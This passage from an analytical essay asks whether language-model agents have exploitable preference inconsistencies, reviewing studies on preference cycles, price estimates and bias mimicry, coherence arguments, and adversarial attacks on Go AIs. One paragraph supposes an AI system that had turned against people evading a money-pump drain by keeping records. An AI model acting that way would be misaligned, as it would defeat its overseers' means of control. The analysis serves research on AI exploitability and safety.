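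An assessor with a long enough record can test this directly by using the first half to plan trades and the second half to calculate what they would have earned. The planner should see each week's prices only when that week comes, and should have to pay to close any positions still open at the end. If the planned trades lose money, the household's past inconsistency would not have helped an exploiter who had only the first half to learn from.

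## Apply the assessment to language models

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and randomly drawing one according to those probabilities. If someone asks it several times to choose between A and B, its answer may vary even though the model hasn't changed. An assessor has to separate this random variation from any stable pattern an outsider could learn, and then find out whether that pattern affects the model's actions as well as its answers.

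### Noise around one ranking

The simplest explanation of inconsistent answers is a single ranking plus noise. In a random utility model, every option has a fixed score. At each choice, the agent adds a random error to each score and takes the option with the higher total. In the strict version used here, the errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, and the agent picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between their scores. It picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time, because noise is less likely to reverse the choice when the gap is wider. Any model of this strict kind satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if the agent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as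 the larger of those two rates.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong stochastic transitivity | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking plus noise | 73% | 73% | 88% | Holds | A, then B, then C |
| Violation without a cycle | 70% | 70% | 60% | Fails | A, then B, then C |
| Violation with a cycle | 70% | 70% | 40% | Fails | A over B, B over C, C over A |

The second row matters for judging exposure because no single ranking with independent noise produces its numbers, yet the agent's majority choices contain no preference cycle. In the third row, the majority choices do contain a cycle, and an exploiter who offers each of the three swaps once completes the round 29% of the time.

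*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the last step in a language model's choice is a random utility model. The language model's internal scores act as the utilities, and the temperature setting controls the size of the errors. Within one question the options can't form a cycle, because each has a single score. But the language model computes new scores for each question, such as "A or B?" and "B or C?", so cycles can arise between questions even though each answer follows the random utility model.

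### Patterns that noise doesn't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models whose weights are public. They asked the models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each question had its own set of 50 items, and they asked about every pair in the set. They used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

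For their noise-only comparison, they calculated how often each item won on average. They then fitted a rule in which an item's chance of winning a comparison never falls as its lead in that average grows. They used this rule to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, and checked whether the real answers fell further short of strong stochastic transitivity than the simulated ones.

With all the wordings and orders pooled, the real answers showed intransitivity beyond noise in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Pooling could itself create inconsistency, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order. They report intransitivity beyond noise in every combination, although their detailed results list 27 of the 28. The average excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.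 The comparison approximates an item's score by its average wins, so the smallest excesses are less reliable than the large ones.

Some of the violations are real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and draws one before each answer, much as Regenwetter and Dana proposed for people. They fitted up to five rankings per model and dataset, and in most cases these predicted answers on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. An outsider who knew this could look for inconsistent answers in comparisons involving Denver.

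The explanation doesn't cover Gemma 3 12B in three of the four datasets, where the fit found only one ranking but the violations were still there. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent confirmation that the rankings exist inside the models.

If the model does have several rankings, its exposure depends on when it draws one. If it draws again before every offer, like the earlier agent with three rankings, an exploiter who repeats refused offers completes a round in 4.5 offers on average. If the model draws once and keeps that ranking for the whole conversation, it pays at most twice and then stops. The experiment doesn't show which case holds, because it presented each question separately.

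### One ranking that predicts most choices

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven other models to choose between outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, or enacting one policy or another. For each model and type of outcome, they fitted a single ranking with noise, then used it to predict choices they had held back. The rankings' mean accuracy was 0.944, and none fell below 0.889.

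The two results would be compatible even if both papers had studied the same models and items. Suppose a model ranks 50 items consistently except that it prefers the last item to the first. A single ranking predicts 1,224 of its 1,225 pairwise choices (99.9%), but the one exception creates 48 three-item cycles. Accuracy measures how many choices the ranking predicts correctly, while the test of strong stochastic transitivity depends on the pattern among the choices it gets wrong and on how firmly the model makes the others. A ranking could even correctly predict every majority choice of a model in the second row of the earlier table.

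High accuracy is therefore good evidence of what the model will usually choose, but weaker evidence that it can't be exploited, because an exploiter needs only the exceptions.

### Whether the preferences affect action

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They promised each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other models compared the work written for a top-third outcome with the work written for a bottom-third outcome, without seeing the promise.

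| What differed between the two prompts | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the panel could detect the change. The models also weren't ignoring the promise, since harmful outcomes made their work worse.

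A model with this gap may still be vulnerable to money pumps, because a pump requires the agent only to accept a swap and pay for it, not to exert effort. A model that says it prefers C to A may well accept C when an exploiter offers it. But the result casts doubt on whether the model would give up anything to get C. If it wouldn't, it resembles the agent that trades around a cycle for free but refuses to pay a cent. An assessor can settle this only by attaching a price to the choice.

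Language models' price estimates can also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate what a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between keeping the second item and paying $10 to exchange it for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

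Suppose a purchasing agent relies on such estimates and estimates that swapping the cheaper item for the more expensive one is worth $15. An exploiter charges the agent $15 for that swap, buys the more expensive item back for $30, and sells the agent the cheaper one for $20. The agent then has its original item and $5 less. As with preference reversals in people, this works only if the agent must trade at the prices it names.

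### Predicting a model's biases from human ones

An exploiter could guess the direction of a preference reversal in a person it had never met. Models learn from human writing, so they might have the same biases as people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this idea on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both already dated when the paper came out. Most of the paper's evidence concerns loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

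One large review of human studies estimated that people weight losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains on average. With no scientific paper in its prompt, GPT-4o weighted losses only 1.09 times as heavily. An exploiter who relied on the human figure would have badly overestimated the model's loss aversion. However, a later analysis of the same human data arrived at 1.07, so the human figure is in dispute.

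The text the models had just read mattered far more. In one study, Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment in which people either avoided or welcomed bets with possible losses, then offered the models the same bets. Qwen's weight on losses averaged about 1.74 after it read that people avoided the bets and 0.94 after it read that they welcomed them. At those averages, it would refuse an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5 in the first case and accept it in the second. The experiment's stated size, either 43 or 10,583 participants, made no detectable difference.

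The models also copied choices that were not evidence of a preference for either currency. After reading that people chose 28 units of one currency over 26 units of another with the same value per unit, the models favoured the first currency, although those people had just taken the larger sum. In a similar study where people did have a preference, 37.5% of the model runs followed it when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, but only 17% did when it halved the expected payoff.

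In another study, the models read the summary of a paper on loss aversion, and their answers moved towards the figure it reported. This is weaker evidence of mimicry, because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided.

Human biases are therefore an unreliable guide to what a model does by default. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) supports this, reporting that describing outcomes only as gains, or asking for buying and selling prices, had small effects on models in auctions that varied between models. A description of human behaviour in the prompt is a better guide, which gives whoever supplies the text a model reads some influence over what it does. In the terms used earlier, this is shifting incoherence that someone else can change.

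### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error changes when it attempts the same task again. They divide error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. With squared errors, the total is bias² plus variance. They call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

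| Answers when the correct answer is 100 | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, that share fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

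This measure is almost unrelated to preference cycles. It requires a correct answer for comparison, and a preference between A and B has none. An agent with a fixed preference cycle can be money-pumped even though its choices have no variance. Variance is high, by contrast, when an agent tosses a coin between equally good options.

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. In the discussion of the post, a member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In another reply, the team defended the link between longer tasks and variance as extremely robust, and explained that the measure describes only the make-up of the errors, not how many there are. If a model cuts its bias² from 100 to 10 and its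 variance from 100 to 50, its total error falls by 70%, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 83%.

Two further posts question the interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes splitting the variance into failures with different causes and remedies.

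The measurements are still useful here. An exploiter can plan around a mistake that repeats. If variance also grows over a long series of trades, long pumps are even more fragile than under constant noise.

### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks language models are exploitable because of how they work, however capable they become. His central point in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* is that picking the most likely answer is a different task from working out what something is worth.

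Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is right.

| | Model's confidence in this set | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it puts A at 30% and B at 40%, following the first set. But it puts "A or B" at 30%, because the other two sets agree on that figure and together have 60% of its confidence. If it trades at these prices, using tickets that pay $100, it buys one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the three sets, weighted by confidence, to get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are consistent.

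Goldstein builds a money pump in the same way. If the model gives the ranking A-B-C a probability of 40%, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A 20% each, it favours A over B, B over C and C over A with a probability of 60% each. Chawla and colleagues fitted this kind of mixture to real answers.

A model that always gives its most likely answer makes all three trades every time, while one that samples its answers completes the round on only 21.6% of first attempts. Goldstein points out that sampling can produce inconsistent choices with as few as two rankings. Sampling therefore makes inconsistency more common, but it also makes each instance less dependable for the exploiter. A user who turns sampling off to get steadier answers may also make a cycle more reliable for the exploiter.

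The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for related questions fit together logically, and that the model remains uncertain enough for its most likely answers to form a cycle. If a single ranking has a probability above 50%, the most likely answer follows that ranking for every pair, so there is no cycle. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to persist because training to predict text penalises overconfident predictions. This is less convincing for models that later go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and can push the probability of one answer close to 100%. A model that reasons before answering might also write out the average and then state it with near certainty. The argument explains how a model can be exploitable, but testing is needed to find out whether a particular model is.

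Goldstein also notes that a model can escape exploitation within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are part of its input and it can keep later ones consistent with them. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) warns that models often do this, so it recommends a fresh session for each question when testing through a chat interface.

The escape can fail if the agent's holdings last longer than its memory. Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent in a new session every morning, with the same bank account and no record of past trades. The agent may be consistent within each session, yet an exploiter can still lead it through a cycle of trades over three days. A log of what the agent has given up, combined with the refusal rule that protected the shopkeeper's customer, would limit the damage.

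Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to drain the resources of an AI system that had turned against them. This safeguard is unreliable because such a system could escape in the same way, by keeping records, and would have good reason to do so.

### The missing test with real trades

A limited literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that ran a complete money pump on a trading agent built on a language model. The closest is Buchanan and Foster's test of 12 models, in which the models made single choices between investment portfolios at no charge. Each portfolio had an expected return and a level of risk, and the model had to answer with a single letter to choose one.

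Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and averaged the results. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Four models passed every check. Most of the others passed at least 95% of them, while Claude 4.5 Haiku failed about one in seven. Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk. This is encouraging, but no single step of a money pump involves such a plainly bad choice.

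The way the options appeared on the page had more effect. When the two portfolios were identical, several models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, which is true of a single choice because the user gets the same portfolio either way. But an agent that keeps switching between equivalent holdings may pay a fee each time.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of them over the other. The worst model's average score is equivalent to changing the odds by a factor of about 15, compared with 1.2 for the best model.

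*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using them to diagnose a particular system rather than as evidence of stable preferences. A direct test would give an agent a budget of play money, let it refuse any offer, and record whether it ever returned to its original holding with less money. The test would compare agents with and without a record of past trades, and include a control group that received the same number of offers with no cycle in them.

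### One defect in many copies

Millions of sessions may run on the same model, so what an exploiter learns from one can apply to the rest, whereas finding a person's inconsistency reveals something about only that person. The exploiter doesn't have to study its victims, because it can buy access to the same model and search for inconsistencies there. A new session with no memory of an earlier loss also won't become wary, as a person usually does after going through a money pump.

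The search costs even less when a model's weights are public. In the earlier example, checking all 4,950 pairs for noisy preferences cost about $13,100 at one cent a question. Buchanan and Foster read a model's exact scores from one run per question, so checking every pair in both orders takes 9,900 runs, or $99 at the same price. The saving is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning varies from run to run.

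Because the model's answers are sampled, the exploiter can't be sure that any one copy will accept a swap. If the errors are independent, they average out over many copies.

Context is a more serious obstacle. Each company gives its copy different instructions, documents and tools, and may train it further. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a chosen level of risk aversion. Gu and colleagues found that small changes in a scenario often moved GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash away from a principle the models had endorsed. These changes show that a model's answer to one prompt is a poor basis for predicting its answer to another, though not all of them are inconsistencies. Someone can coherently sacrifice one person to save five but refuse to sacrifice two.

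Updating a model can remove the defect. In Chawla and colleagues' car dilemmas, the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of only 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order, so an exploiter who had mapped the older model would have had to start again. A company that hosts its own model can replace every copy on the same day, and a report from one victim may be enough to prompt the company to do so. Copies of public weights on other people's computers don't change until their owners replace them.

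Suppose finding a defect in a language model costs $10,000, and each copy with the defect loses $30 to the exploiter. If every copy has it, the exploiter breaks even after 334 copies. If differences in context leave the defect in only one copy in five, and each failed attempt costs $1, the exploiter gains $5.20 per attempt on average and needs 1,924 attempts to break even. At 100 attempts a day, that takes 20 days. An update that removed the defect after two weeks would leave the exploiter about $2,700 short.

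## Judge which defects selection removes

A company that replaces its model after a victim reports a loss is selecting for models that don't lose money in that way. Training, redesign and competition do something similar, because they keep what does well and change or drop what does badly. But selection acts only on losses that happen, and an exploiter usually can't cause a loss without first predicting the defect. Many people still expect selection to make capable agents coherent. *Math for AI safety* gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents to behave as if they maximised expected utility. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) expects strong AI systems that compete in markets to have coherent preferences, so that nobody can money-pump them.

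### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a more careful case in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. His first example is a money pump in which someone pays $50 for each taxi ride from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley.

His second example is the Allais paradox. Experimenters often find that most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose a switch and two ten-sided dice decide the outcome. With the switch at A, you win $1 million if the first die shows 9. With the switch at B, you win $5 million if the first die shows 9 and the second shows anything but 0. Someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the first die then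 shows 9, A has become a certain $1 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

Yudkowsky argues that a process strong enough to produce a very capable agent will tend to remove waste like this, provided the waste is easy to notice and fix. The agent, its programmers or its training can remove it by responding to particular losses, even if nobody recognises it as irrational. If a person can foresee the waste, the agent can probably foresee it too, and will remove it if it is large enough to matter. He concludes that people will not be able to "specifically predict in advance any large coherence violation" in such an agent.

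Yudkowsky thinks coherence would take too much computation, so he does not conclude that the agent will be coherent. An agent might give a mathematical claim a probability of 0.3, then later give 0.5 to both that claim and a helpful lemma being true, because the lemma suggested a proof. Someone who compared the two answers would see that they conflict, but might not have been able to predict the conflict. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that advanced agents will strictly obey some limited version of the consistency rules. But nobody knows what that version would be, so he bases any practical conclusions on what people can predict.

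He also admits several loopholes. A process might be strong enough to produce a capable agent and still be certain to miss one kind of incoherence, which the agent itself might then tolerate. Some predictable incoherence may do no damage and so not be worth removing. Someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power, and prevent it from changing itself. The argument may not apply at all to some kinds of mind, and an unknown alternative to expected-utility theory may work better. For these reasons, he warns against any plan for safe AI that depends on advanced agents becoming coherent.

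The last loophole matters most for judging exposure. Yudkowsky assumes that if we can't predict any particular violation of coherence, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He sees no relevant case where this fails, but concedes that there could be one. Hidden incoherence is such a case when we judge exposure, because an assessor who can't find a preference cycle has little reason to treat the agent as safe from an exploiter who has the resources to test every pair.

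### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer if the agent makes no error that the observer can systematically predict. For beliefs, this means the observer can't tell which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. For actions, it means the agent does at least as well, by its own preferences, as it would with the best strategy the observer can think of.

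Large stock markets come close to the first kind of efficiency. Hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a big company's share price over the next month, although prices can be badly wrong. For the second kind, the article's example is a modern chess program playing an ordinary person. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the person should assume they have misunderstood the position. A grandmaster with hours to study the game might be right to disagree.

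An agent can be efficient in this sense and still have many defects. Suppose its preferences among 100 items contain ten reversed pairs, each of which creates a cycle. An observer who knows there are ten reversed pairs, but not which ones they are, knows the agent is incoherent. If she picked a pair at random, though, she would be right only about one time in 500. After asking the agent about all 4,950 pairs, she can name all ten. The agent is then no longer efficient relative to her, even though its preferences haven't changed.

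Being unpredictable doesn't make an agent efficient either. The dealer couldn't tell when the stamp collector would overpay, but she knew he would lose about $3.40 a round on average. She could also see that he would do better by using his average valuation every time.

The observer does not have to be more capable than the agent, either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The adversaries lose to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by exploiting a single defect, steering it into positions it misjudges. Human experts can use the same method.

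### Ten defects

Suppose an agent has ten defects and loses $1 each time one is triggered. Adversaries can predict three of them and trigger each 100 times per period. Nobody can predict the other seven, but each is triggered once per period by chance.

| Defects | Number | Triggers per defect | Loss per defect | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries can predict | 3 | 100 | $100 | $300 |
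| Only chance triggers | 7 | 1 | $1 | $7 |

All ten defects are equally serious when triggered, but the pressure to remove each of the first three is a hundred times greater than for each of the other seven. If a repair costs $20, repairing one of the three pays for itself within a fifth of a period, whereas repairing one of the seven takes 20 periods to do so.

Selection that compares agents' results is even less sensitive to small losses. Suppose two agents differ only in one defect, and each agent's earnings also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $50 per period. If the defect costs $100 per period, the agent without it has at least a 95% chance of being ahead after two periods. If the defect costs $1 per period, reaching that chance takes about 13,500 periods, because the number of periods needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss.

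Predictability matters here only because it makes triggers more frequent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. If one of the three predictable defects concerns a rare mineral that no adversary owns, that defect does not harm the agent.

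A corporation's mistake can last even when it is predictable. According to the efficiency article, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or reverses some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because the investors had no way to profit from correcting it themselves.

### Four ways to stop the losses

The agent can stop the adversaries by repairing the three preferences, but it could also make its choices random, conceal its preferences or refuse the losing trades. Suppose randomising makes the adversaries lose as much on wrong guesses as they gain on right ones, so they give up. Once they stop exploiting a defect, chance triggers it once per period, as it does the other defects.

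| Response to the three defects | Adversaries take | Chance takes | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $7 | 10 |
| Repair the preferences | $0 | $7 | 7 |
| Refuse the losing trades | $0 | $7 | 10 |
| Randomise | $0 | $10 | 10 |
| Conceal the preferences | $0 | $10 | 10 |

The agent that repairs its preferences and the one that refuses the trades lose the same amount, so selection on losses alone could never favor one over the other. The other two lose only $3 more. With the same random variation in earnings as before, that difference would take about 1,500 periods to detect reliably.

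Selection on total profit would also tend to favour the cheapest response. Randomising can be expensive, as it was for the agent that tossed a coin between a $10 option and an $8 one. Refusing costs little if the agent already keeps a record of its trades. These costs don't depend on whether the agent's preferences have become consistent.

If chance, rather than an adversary, triggered the three defects 100 times each, concealing them would save nothing, because these losses don't depend on anyone knowing where the defects are. Randomising would save nothing either if the agent still had the defects whenever chance would trigger them. Only repairing or refusing would help. So in this model adversaries apply stronger selection pressure than chance does, but the agent has more ways to reduce its losses to them.

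### Avoiding losses without maximising expected utility

Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because otherwise someone could exploit it. The argument works only if there is a money pump against every way of breaking the rules of expected utility, and he finds that nobody has produced one for the rule called continuity.

Continuity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you will give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C, as long as C is unlikely enough. An agent that breaks this rule might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.1% chance or a one in a billion chance. This isn't a sure loss, because the payment might prevent C. Selection against sure losses would therefore not remove this preference.

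In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT), the philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on completeness, the rule that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. In his example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg.

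Such a person might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus $1, but their preferences don't require them to make either trade. Thornley suggests that they never choose anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, once they have given up the egg, they refuse the egg minus $1. The same rule protected the shopkeeper's customer, but the customer had to refuse a swap it wanted because its preferences were cyclic. Thornley proves that an agent with transitive preferences (whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) never has to act against its strict preferences to follow the rule, provided it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

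Bales suspects that a money pump against incomplete preferences works when the aim is to predict behaviour. Even if he is right, an agent can avoid these losses by following Thornley's rule, without changing its preferences.

Real agents often don't know which trades are coming. Someone who gives up the egg for a mystery box may find that everything in the box is worse than the egg, so the rule can't help. Thornley argues that the person's preferences need not be at fault in this case, because the person may only have lacked information. Anyone selecting agents therefore can't tell from a loss alone whether the agent has bad preferences or lacked information. Selection could reduce such losses by producing agents that forecast offers better but have the same preferences.

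We can also infer little about an agent's behaviour from its coherence unless we know what it wants. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We could describe this agent as maximising expected utility if it wanted a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent which looks coherent from outside may still have conflicting preferences, which give it a reason to change. An assessor therefore has to find out what the agent wanted before treating a round trip as a loss, since the taxi passenger, for example, may have wanted a tour of the Bay Area.

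### When one repair removes many defects

The best reply to the ten-defect model is that the defects may share a cause. Suppose all ten exist because the agent compares items two at a time, and would disappear if it gave each item a price and always used it. If that change costs $60, it is worth making to avoid the $300 the agent is losing to adversaries. It would also remove the other seven defects, although the $7 they cost might never have justified the change.

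*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 language models and found that more capable models were less likely to have preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the cycles arose because models favoured an option for its position in the question. The paper counts those too, on the grounds that the model is incoherent either way. The result is some evidence of a general repair of incoherence, but it doesn't show that pressure from exploitation caused the improvement.

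Other tests suggest that consistency often fails to spread. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) takes outcomes that models have ranked and creates a series of better and better versions of each. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to an improved version of A, and that improved version to A. The results for 100 such series cast doubt on earlier claims that language models have coherent values. Size alone didn't determine the scores. The smallest model scored 58.2% when it reasoned before answering, while two larger versions scored 54.1% and 41.3% without reasoning. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also found that larger models are not always more consistent in their probabilities, and can get worse on one rule while improving in other ways.

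Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. They then built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, works out how such a trader's bets would move the answers, and reports the adjusted answers. They used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, and corrected for one or two kinds of inconsistency at a time. The forecaster became more consistent on the kinds they corrected for, but didn't reliably improve on the others or become more accurate.

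In one of their examples, a local correction can leave a gap as large as before. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a reworded version and 70% to a rewording of that. If the forecaster corrects each answer using only the next one, the first two become about 55% and 65%, which are still ten points apart.

An agent can also pass a set of tests without becoming coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass three of their ten checks, but an exploiter could still take money from it. It would give 50% to P, to Q if P is true, and to P and Q both being true. The exploiter sells it a ticket for $0.50 that pays $1 if P and Q are both true. He then buys two tickets from it. One costs $0.50, pays $1 if P and Q are both true, and refunds the price if P is false. The other costs $0.25 and pays $0.50 if P is true. He makes $0.25 whatever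 happens.

General improvement looks more promising than these corrections. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, particularly about conditional probabilities. Selecting for accuracy may give a forecaster a better picture of the world and so remove many inconsistencies at once, even if nobody is exploiting them.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe a predictable defect in current models. They asked six models whether conversations broke any of a set of rules, presenting the rules either all together or one at a time. The models were usually more lenient when given all the rules together. The two methods disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40–80% with 57 rules. An outsider therefore knows which way a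 model is likely to err before testing it.

Training can substantially reduce the disagreement. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to make its verdicts on the whole set of rules match its verdicts on individual rules, but they say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. So consistency alone doesn't determine which verdict remains after training, and even a judge that found every rule broken in every conversation would be consistent.

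### When adversaries improve

Adversaries may also learn to predict more defects. If they discover one of the remaining seven each period, and the agent repairs each defect after losing $100 to it, selection against predictable losses will have removed all the incoherence after seven periods. This depends on the agent repairing its defects and having only a few of them.

The research on Go suggests that the list can be very long. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied attempts to defend KataGo against the adversaries described above. KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, and the defended version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended version, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. It then won 92% of its games with only a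 slight variation on its old strategy.

They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. Each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games. But a new adversary beat the final defender in 81% of games at one setting, after training with less than 5% as much computing power. The attacks still exploited KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones arranged in a ring, using variations that people found easy to handle.

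A bad move in Go is not incoherence, and the usual name for this strategy, "cyclic attack", refers to the ring of stones, not to a preference cycle. But the experiments show that an agent can become efficient relative to every adversary it has met and still have the same general weakness. The defence did help, since the final version was harder to beat when it had more time to search.

### Losses without an adversary

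The taxi passenger loses $150 even if no driver knows anything about their preferences. *Agency and Coherence* describes simple creatures with random reflexes, some of which keep undoing what they have just done. In an environment with no other agents, such a creature falls into a trap only by chance. Once coherent agents appear, they seek out the incoherent ones and take their resources. The post notes that most AI models train alone, which puts less pressure on them to be coherent, but suggests that even this pressure adds up over enough training.

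The ten-defect model gives the same result if selection acts over a long enough time. Over 1,000 periods, each of the seven defects costs $1,000, far more than the $20 needed to repair it. But this requires a process that adds up the losses and traces them to their cause. Competition based only on agents' noisy overall results would need about 13,500 periods to favour the repair of just one defect.

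An agent that makes long plans may trigger its own defects much more often than chance would. If its planning triggers each of the seven defects unknown to adversaries 50 times per period, each of the seven costs $50. Selection pressure against the three known defects is then only twice as strong as against these seven, instead of a hundred times as strong. Bales grants that an agent can lose money this way without an exploiter, but says this justifies removing only the defects likely to arise naturally.

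Coherence may also make an agent slower. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never makes errors with one that errs on 1% of steps but takes 1% less time per step. In a task of up to 68 steps, the faster agent is more likely than not to make no errors, so it usually wins. In longer tasks, the coherent agent has the advantage.

Grace describes three ways that losses could push agents towards coherence. An agent may reform itself, be reformed by its makers or a selection process, or lose out to more coherent competitors. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 for a more restricted membership than the original $5 one. The gym didn't need to predict this, and the owner has a reason to fix the assistant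 as soon as they see the bill.

Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. They evidently haven't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She cautions that computers have sometimes done quickly what took biological and cultural evolution that long, so the human record may be a poor guide to AI.

Predictable errors, which are the easiest to exploit, may also disappear first for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, the errors that repeated shrank much faster than the errors that varied. No adversary was involved, so the disappearance of an agent's predictable errors is weak evidence that adversaries removed them.

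### When the agent looks for its own defects
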